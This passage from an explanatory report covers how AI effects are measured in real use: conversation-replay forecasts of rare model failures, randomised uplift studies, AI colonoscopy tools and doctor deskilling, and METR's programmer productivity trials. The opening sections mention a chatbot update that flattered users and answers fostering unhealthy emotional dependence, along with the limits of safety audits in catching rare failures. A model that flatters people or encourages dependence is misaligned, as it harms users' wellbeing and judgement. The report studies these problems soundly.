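A simulation can only find failures that occur in its sample. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations and researchers replay one million. The chance that the failure appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

Developers replaying conversations would probably see no examples of a failure that occurs in about 1 in 10 million conversations, yet a service with a billion conversations a week would have about 100 such failures every week. They would have to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In its own experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

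Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern dangerous chemicals, and that 1 in 100,000 of those conversations produces a failure. Replaying a million of them should then produce about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the rate for the whole service. This works only if the researchers know which kinds of conversation are risky. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, such as operate a laboratory robot, old conversations may contain no request that would trigger the failure, so OpenAI continues to use deliberate attacks and tests aimed at particular dangers.

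### Yesterday's users

The forecasts describe how a new model would answer people who were talking to an old one. They can be wrong because the simulation is inaccurate or because users ask different things after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error for GPT-5.4.

The researchers first took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had the same model answer them again in the simulation. Apart from chance, any gap between the simulated and real rates of a behaviour had to come from the simulation, for example from a search tool that worked differently. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to these conversations with its simulated answers to older conversations from the time of GPT-5.2. Both sets of answers came from the same model and simulation, so this gap reflected a change in the conversations.

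Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI considers this good news because it is easier to make a simulation more faithful than to foresee what users will ask.

However, the finding covers a mild case. Only about six weeks separated the two sets of conversations, and both came from the same product with broadly similar models. Williams and colleagues warn that the finding is not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They now think that sampling only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

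A shift in what people ask can greatly change the rate of harmful answers, even if the model's answer to each question stays the same. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 100 of every 100,000 legal questions and to 1 of every 100,000 other questions. If 1% of yesterday's questions were about law, the simulation will forecast about 2 harmful answers per 100,000. But if the new model is so good at law that people start to consult it instead of a solicitor, legal questions might rise to 10% of the total, and the real rate would be about 11 per 100,000. The forecast would be too low by a factor of more than five, even though the simulation measured the model correctly, because the model's quality changed what people asked. This is an example of performative prediction.

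In principle, developers could correct for such shifts as new conversations arrive. But they can't use a replay to learn what people do with the answers, because the user in a replayed conversation never reads the new answer and so can't trust it too much, act on it or come back the next day for more. In the invented office, a replay would measure the drafting tool's error rate but not how carefully the reviewer checks the drafts.

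The same limit applies to the emotional reliance category, which counts answers that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1, but even a perfect forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent. Researchers using the method also still have to choose what to count. None of the 20 categories was specifically for flattery, so a simulation of the April 2025 update would have exposed the problem only if the audit had recognised it as a new kind of misbehaviour.

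### Measuring AI in the settings where people use it

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a project at Virginia State University intended to study users directly. It is meant to measure what Schwartz and Waters call "user entropy", the varied and unpredictable ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a system to their own purposes. Ordinary tests treat this variation as noise to remove.

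Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks provide abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots and user studies provide contextual knowledge of what happened in one place. Systematic knowledge comes from following many sites over time, and a manager could use it to learn whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether employees are losing skills. Deployment Simulation takes its prompts from real use on a very large scale, but its results concern only the model, so it does not fit neatly into any of these layers.

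FRAME would have two parts. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of people would carry out set tasks remotely with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned the systems. A "metrics hub" would turn these accounts into regular indicators of how useful a system is, where it causes friction and how well it holds up. Organisations could then compare products without each paying for its own trial.

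The plan would add the human responses to the AI that a replay leaves out. But panel members working on set tasks do not have an employee's deadlines and manager, and a short session would not show a slow loss of skill. People also cannot reliably report some of the ways they adapt, as with the programmers who were confident in code that contained defects they had missed, so the sandbox would need to check the quality of the finished work as well as collect descriptions of it. Schwartz and Waters describe a design but do not yet report results.

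Randomised trials known as "human uplift studies" measure more directly how access to an AI changes people's performance at a task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, on subjects including biological risks, software and medicine. The experts described several ways AI makes the usual methods harder to apply. The developer may update the model halfway through, so participants receive different treatments. People in the comparison group may already use AI in their daily work. Users also get better at using AI, so a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

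The studies were mostly small, with a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 75%, but would usually miss an increase to 60%. A study of this size can reveal a large effect on the people who use a system but not the rare harms that a replay of a million conversations might uncover, so neither method can replace the other.

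Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies, including keeping the model version fixed throughout a study and phasing rollouts. A company that has to release a system in steps anyway can randomly choose who receives it first and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The comparison lasts only until the last group gets access, so a company that wants to measure slow effects has to make some people wait longer than is technically necessary.

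## AI in colonoscopy, from trials to routine use

In 2022 the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) could afford an AI tool for colonoscopy at only some of its hospitals. It equipped those hospitals first and compared them with the rest, as a company could do with a phased release. Many randomised trials had already found that such tools help doctors, but several studies of everyday use had found no benefit. In 2025 a Polish study raised the concern that doctors who work with such tools may become worse at working without them.

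### The tool and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large intestine and inspects the lining, mainly while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents some cases of colorectal cancer. The disease killed about 918,000 people worldwide in 2024 (Wan, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Colorectal Cancer*). The AI tool, known as computer-aided detection, analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The tool does not steer the camera, so it can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the doctor never inspects.

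Researchers usually judge these tools by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding more than one in the same patient doesn't raise the rate. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer after the examination. The rate is therefore a convenient substitute for cancer itself, which may take years to appear.

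But the link between detection rates and cancer comes largely from comparing doctors, and a doctor with a high detection rate is probably thorough in other ways too. A tool could raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas without making doctors more thorough. According to the VA study's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, most of the extra adenomas are very small, and experts think few of those matter. Finding them also has a downside, because guidelines recommend an earlier repeat examination for patients with several adenomas.

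### Gains in trials, doubts in everyday practice

The early trials were encouraging. In one trial of 685 patients, the detection rate was 40.4% without the tool and 54.8% with it (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 44 randomised trials and found a rise from 36.7% to 44.7%, a relative increase of about a fifth. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the meta-analysis also covered trials in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row, so that the second could reveal what the first had missed. In those trials, doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without the tool and 16.1% with it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a larger analysis of 48 trials and 38,986 patients, found relative gains in detection of 15% to 26% for the three products with the most reliable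 evidence.

Results from everyday practice were weaker. A 2024 meta-analysis of non-randomised studies, *Lack of effectiveness of computer aided detection for colorectal neoplasia*, found no significant benefit. Without random assignment, differences between the patients could have hidden a benefit, but some randomised trials in ordinary settings were also disappointing. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the tool and 37.7% without it. The randomised trial *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant improvement either. In Taiwan, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup. The gain came from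 tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

One possible reason for the gap is that doctors in a trial can see whether the tool is on. An investigator who hopes it works may unintentionally search harder when boxes appear on the screen, or less hard when they don't. The early trials also took place in favourable conditions. In GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), the gastroenterologist Muhammad Ali Butt said that most of the evidence came from academic centres under "fairly controlled conditions". Enthusiasts at such centres may use the tool better than an average doctor would, or try harder during a study.

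In everyday practice, doctors can also leave the tool off. Suppose it raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, but doctors switch it on in only half of their examinations. Detection at the hospital then rises by 4 points. A trial in which every patient in one group gets the tool would measure the 8-point effect of using it. A study comparing detection before and after the hospital bought the tool would measure the 4-point effect of having it available, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

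Low use also makes the effect harder to detect. Starting from 36.7%, a study needs roughly 590 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 8 points, but about 2,300 for a rise of 4. The trial at seven hospitals analysed only 497 patients in total. Its 0.7-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to +9, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and the full average gain in the 44 trials. Some of the gap between trials and routine use may therefore be due to small studies.

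### Before and after AI in Poland

Doctors' behaviour on days without the tool could also have distorted the trials. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using a detection tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The equipment switched the tool on or off by date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

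The main comparison covered 1,443 examinations without AI, some from about three months before the tool was introduced and some from about three months after. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

| Period | Tool | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
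| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without the tool fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors now missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found some. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them.

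This would be a serious case of deskilling if the tool caused it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. One important change was the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the tool's arrival at all four centres. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

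In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. The centres had stopped screening, so their total workload may have grown much less than that count.

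A change in which patients were examined is at least as plausible an explanation. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those the centres had previously prioritised. The later patients were more often men, who tend to have more adenomas, but also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age group, and the decline remained. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

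Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. Their vigilance may have declined by more than the tool could make up for, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without the tool.

The decline was also uneven. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points, and the other two fell by less. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. Among the 14 male doctors it fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, and that smaller change could be due to chance. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. An unusually high rate over three months is partly luck, so the rate over the next three months will probably be lower even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues mention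 this possibility for the centres.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully because the tool usually does it could recover quickly after a reminder, whereas one who has lost the ability would need retraining. The Polish data cannot distinguish a change in habits from a loss of skill. In a later reply to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating", and Sánchez likewise classes it as a signal that needs further testing.

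If the hypothesis is right, it also weakens some of the evidence for the tool. After the tool was introduced, detection was 2.9 points higher with it on than with it off, and a trial limited to those months would have shown a gain. But the doctors' work on days without AI would not represent ordinary practice, because the tool had already changed how they worked. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the benefit measured in other trials where the same doctors worked both with and without AI.

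### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations that the doctors performed between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori was also a researcher on the Polish study.

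The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors did better while the tool was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent rise in the inexperienced doctors' rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, is mostly a selection effect. Three of them, all with below-average rates from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so their colleagues with higher rates counted for more. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, almost no change remained.

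The lack of a significant change does not show that skills were unaffected. For the inexperienced group, which started at 31.9%, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 27% to 39%. For the experienced group, which is more similar to the Polish doctors and started at 28.3%, the range is about 23% to 31%. A moderate loss is therefore possible, though probably not one as large as the main Polish estimate.

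All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so time may also have affected the result. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in between could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the tool. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never received the tool. The mix of patients also changed. The share of the inexperienced doctors' patients who had inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%, and the doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease.

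Another limit is that only 13 doctors performed the 5,013 examinations, which is a small sample for judging how doctors respond to AI. Among the experienced doctors, three had lower rates at the end and three had higher ones. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. With so few doctors, an average of no change could hide losses of skill in some and gains in others.

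The Norwegian and Polish results may both be correct, because the doctors were working under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether and knew they had to find every polyp themselves. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once the tool is gone. The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres and includes some that are not adenomas. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, hardly changed. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have shown a similar decline.

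Other studies have not found deskilling either. In a three-year Japanese study, detection without the tool did not decline after its introduction, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that experience gained over the three years could also explain it. For trainees, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors in Poland and found better quality among those who had learned with AI. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the same result.

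### Comparing changes between hospitals

A comparison with hospitals that don't have the tool can remove much of the uncertainty in these studies. Suppose detection rises from 30% to 33% at newly equipped hospitals. Over the same period, it falls from 34% to 32% at hospitals without the tool, because doctors everywhere have started to refer younger patients.

Somebody who looks only at the equipped hospitals will conclude that the tool added 3 points. Somebody who compares the two groups only at the end, 33% against 32%, will conclude that it added 1 point. The first calculation ignores the younger patients, and the second ignores the fact that the equipped hospitals started 4 points lower. If the equipped hospitals would also have lost 2 points without the tool, they would have ended at 28%. The tool therefore added 5 points:

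(33 − 30) − (32 − 34) = 3 − (−2) = 5.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If managers give the tool to the keenest hospitals, that assumption is doubtful, because those hospitals might have improved anyway. Choosing the order of a staged rollout by lot makes the assumption more plausible and turns the rollout into a randomised trial.

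In Poland, data from a few centres without AI would have shown how much the end of screening alone changed detection rates. If rates at those centres had fallen by 5 points, AI could account for only 1 point of the 6-point fall.

### The rollout in the veterans' hospitals

The VA bought more than 100 of the devices in late 2022. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities that received them between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. The data covered 334,200 colonoscopies by 816 doctors. The researchers assigned each comparison facility a random "deployment date" to split its records into before and after periods, as at the equipped facilities.

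| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hospitals with the tool | 30% | 33% | +3 |
| Invented hospitals without it | 34% | 32% | −2 |
| 42 VA facilities with the tool | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 VA facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

The difference between the two changes at the VA is 4.9 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, Dominitz and colleagues found that the tool raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. From a starting rate of 50.7%, this increase in the odds gives a rate of about 55.6%, which agrees with the 4.9-point difference. In relative terms, detection rose by about a tenth, half as much as in the 44 earlier trials, though the VA doctors started from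 a much higher rate.

How far this counts as an experiment depends on how the VA chose the facilities. According to both Dominitz and colleagues and the registry entry, it selected them at random, and the registry entry adds that there was not enough money to equip every site. The researchers also sensibly excluded hospitals that had acquired the tool in other ways, since those were probably the keenest. But according to a summary of a conference talk by Dominitz, the VA distributed the tool strategically, giving priority to facilities with lower detection rates and to a wide geographical spread. The VA could have done both, for example by drawing lots within regions or giving low-performing sites a better chance, but neither the study's abstract nor the registry entry describes such a procedure.

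The official record is not entirely clear either. A later copy of the registry entry, from Syfrah (2023), describes the project as a "cluster randomized study" (one that randomizes whole sites instead of individual patients) but classifies its design as observational. The researchers submitted the entry in May 2023, seven months after the first deployments.

If weak hospitals were given priority, the results could exaggerate the tool's effect, because some of those hospitals would have been recovering from an unlucky period anyway. The distortion seems small, though, because the equipped facilities started only 1.1 points below the others. Even if they would have closed that whole gap without the tool, 3.8 of the 4.9 points would remain.

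Among doctors who began with detection rates below 40%, 55% of those at equipped facilities reached 40% or more in the later period, compared with 20% of those at other facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The comparison was necessary because some doctors improved without the tool, so the 55% figure alone might overstate its effect.

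The gain was similar at every skill level, even among doctors who had already been finding adenomas in more than 65% of examinations, and it did not depend on experience. Dominitz had expected the weaker doctors to benefit most. The VA result conflicts with the Norwegian one, although both studies used the same product, GI Genius. The VA study was much larger and counted adenomas of every size, so it could have detected a gain that the Norwegian study missed. The two results would be compatible if most of that gain consisted of tiny adenomas, but the VA researchers could not check this because they had no data on polyp size.

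The VA study measured the effect of making the tool available, because nobody recorded whether doctors had it switched on during each examination. In a survey of 124 doctors who had it, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, and half thought it gave too many false alarms. Their impressions of its benefit were less favourable than the data, with 40% having noticed no effect on their detection rate and 46% believing it had improved slightly (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

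The result also counts against one explanation of the earlier trials, that AI appeared to help only because relying on it had made doctors less vigilant without it. Doctors at the unequipped VA facilities had no tool at work to rely on, so such an effect could hardly have lowered their detection rate. The tool still produced a gain, although any carelessness it caused at the equipped sites would have reduced the measured benefit. Even so, Budzyń and colleagues may be right that other trials exaggerated the benefit.

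### Unaided skill and cancer

The VA used these findings and the survey to justify buying the tool for all its facilities. But the study did not test how well the doctors at equipped sites would have done without it. Dominitz compared the tool to a car's blind-spot indicator, which may make drivers who depend on it more likely to have an accident in a car without one, but may also prevent accidents. A quarter of the surveyed doctors worried about relying on the tool too much.

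Researchers could measure both effects during a rollout by having equipped hospitals switch the tool off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and by also following hospitals without it. Suppose that doctors at unequipped hospitals find adenomas in 50% of patients, while those at equipped hospitals find them in 55% with the tool on and 47% with it off. Adopting the tool then raises detection by 5 points while it works, but if it breaks down, detection will be 3 points lower than if the hospital had never bought it. Comparing only the equipped hospitals' results with the tool on and off would show a gain of 8 points, which overstates the benefit of adopting it. Researchers need the unequipped hospitals to see that 3 of those 8 points come from doctors getting worse.

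Whether those 3 points matter depends on how often doctors work without the tool and on what it fails to mark. At the VA, the tool did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, polyps that can also become cancerous and are harder to see than adenomas. If doctors wait for the tool to mark polyps instead of searching for them, they may miss more of these lesions even while their adenoma detection rate rises.

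van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulations with the tool off. They see nothing wrong with doctors shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the lining, provided that they can still cope when the AI fails or misleads them. Practice without the tool has a cost if the VA's estimate is right, since patients examined on those days lose its benefit. Simulations would avoid that cost, but doctors may search more carefully in an exercise than on an ordinary day.

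The VA has since distributed 385 devices to 153 facilities and begun to record their use in the software where doctors document each procedure. It can therefore study how often doctors use the tool and how many patients later develop cancer, though it no longer has a comparison group. The original comparison had about six months of follow-up, which is long enough to measure adenoma detection but too short to detect a slow loss of skill or most of the cancers that a better examination would have prevented.

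A large analysis of American health records, reported by GI & Hepatology News in 2026, found that colonoscopy with AI was associated with nearly half the rate of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between scheduled examinations. The comparison was with earlier practice, so other improvements in care over the same years could account for some of the difference. A trial now under way in Europe randomly assigns whole groups and, according to Calafiore, should show whether the tools reduce colorectal cancer and deaths from it.

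## Measuring whether AI speeds up programmers

Researchers who study programmers lost their comparison group because many programmers who had got used to AI no longer wanted to work without it. Nobody decided this, whereas the VA gave up its comparison group by buying the colonoscopy tool for every facility. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. It began a second trial that August with newer tools, but so many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks that METR considers the results unreliable.

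### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 of the 246 tasks and forbidding it on the rest. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported how long each task took, including any corrections after a colleague's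 review.

Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoids a weakness of some earlier studies, which counted lines of code or completed changes. Programmers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three, and so appear more productive than they are. Other studies gave everyone the same exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server, and those with AI took 56% less time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did a more complex task, and AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

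METR found instead that tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost nobody had expected a slowdown. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
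|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they thought AI made them faster when it made them slower, and using it for the trial hardly changed their minds. A company that ran a pilot and only asked its staff would have recorded a 20% time saving. One reason for the error may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer can't compare how long it takes with AI and without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

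Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues think AI could already have saved a lot of time on a small new project, where several of these causes would matter less.

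The result therefore concerns a particular group of experts using the tools of early 2025. The trial also had only sixteen participants. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, if AI's effect varied between them as much as effects do in medicine and economics. That is a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to programmers in general. It doesn't excuse the forecasters' error, though, because they were predicting the result of this trial and had detailed information about it.

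### Why the second trial gave no reliable answer

The second trial was much larger, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

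The figure of an 18% productivity gain comes from ten people, and METR does not trust the data behind it. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects some online posts that presented the gain as proven.

The main problem was that some programmers and tasks were left out of the trial. By late 2025 many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them than before refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

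Other problems arose after the tasks had been assigned. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If programmers tend to abandon the slowest unaided tasks, timing only the finished ones will make unaided work look faster than it is. The quality of some programmers' work also differed between the two conditions, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation in one of them, so the times were not always for comparable work.

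Agents also made time hard to record. Suppose a programmer sets an agent to work on one task for 40 minutes, does a second task by hand in the meantime, and then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's work. Both tasks are done after an hour. But if the programmer records 60 minutes for the first task and 40 for the second, the total is 100 minutes, which leaves out the time saved by working in parallel.

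### How withheld tasks distort the result

Suppose programmers have 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 60% on the other half, so the true average saving is 35%. The programmers dread doing the second kind by hand and withhold 40 of those 50 tasks. The trial then covers 50 tasks with a small saving and 10 with a large one, and it measures

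(50 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 60 ≈ 18%.

Random assignment does not help, because it makes the comparison fair only among the 60 tasks that remain. A larger trial would not help either. With ten times as many tasks and the same habit of withholding, the estimate would still be about 18%, with a narrower margin of error.

The example assumes that the programmers know which tasks AI speeds up most. If AI would in fact have saved no time on the 40 withheld tasks, the true average would be only 11% and the trial would have overstated it. The first trial makes this a fair worry, but people can misjudge the size of AI's effect and still rank tasks correctly, and there is some evidence that these programmers did. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where the programmers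 had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing people and tasks, which raised the saving to 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect, and it warns that no such adjustment can truly correct for data that nobody collected.

METR believes that the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than its raw results suggest, partly because of what participants reported and partly because the most enthusiastic AI users were missing from the study. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses stronger wording, saying the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it depends on the argument about the missing users, since neither confidence interval rules out a slowdown.

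### Measuring before people adopt the tool

Anyone staging a release should measure unaided work early. Once a tool is popular, few people will agree to go without it, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Their unaided skill may also have declined by then, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit, as may have happened in some colonoscopy trials. This is the control dilemma applied to measurement, because the comparison is easiest to make while the tool still matters little. METR could run its first trial as planned because in early 2025 enough experienced programmers were still willing to do half of their tasks without AI.

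An early result goes out of date as the tools improve, so it helps to keep the tasks and repeat the test. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks that people would repeat with every new model, with an estimate of how long each task takes without AI. For 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model. An organisation that has not yet adopted AI can measure the times without AI instead of guessing them. Before buying its drafting tool, the invented office could time its reviewers on a sample of drafts, count the errors they miss, and set aside similar drafts for later tests.

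### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has proposed several changes to its study design, including shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the rules. Higher pay may not be enough, though. At $50 an hour, the programmer who avoided 20-hour tasks would have earned $1,000 for doing one by hand and $100 for doing it with AI, but still did not want to risk having to do it by hand.

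Another option is to assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Participants would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, since they might have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because programmers differ greatly in speed and the trial would no longer compare each person's work with and without AI.

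Giving everyone the same task stops participants from withholding tasks, but it makes the study less realistic. Participants in the 2023 trial wrote a web server, a common exercise that probably resembled much of the AI's training data. People can still refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

METR avoided that last problem by comparing two AIs. In the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

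This design should remain usable however dependent people become on AI, because nobody has to work without it. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next. On this task, Fable 5 would make people 2.7 times as fast as they are unaided if Opus 4.6 had made them 1.5 times as fast, but only about 1.5 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had slowed them down by a fifth. The trial has no unaided baseline, so its results fit both cases. It also covers only one task, with a clear measure of success that many programming tasks lack.

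METR also tests agents working alone, which requires no human comparison group, but such tests become too easy as models improve. By early 2026, the best models could do almost all the tasks in its expanded set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Even a perfect test of this kind would leave out the time people spend instructing an agent and checking its work.

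### Records and surveys

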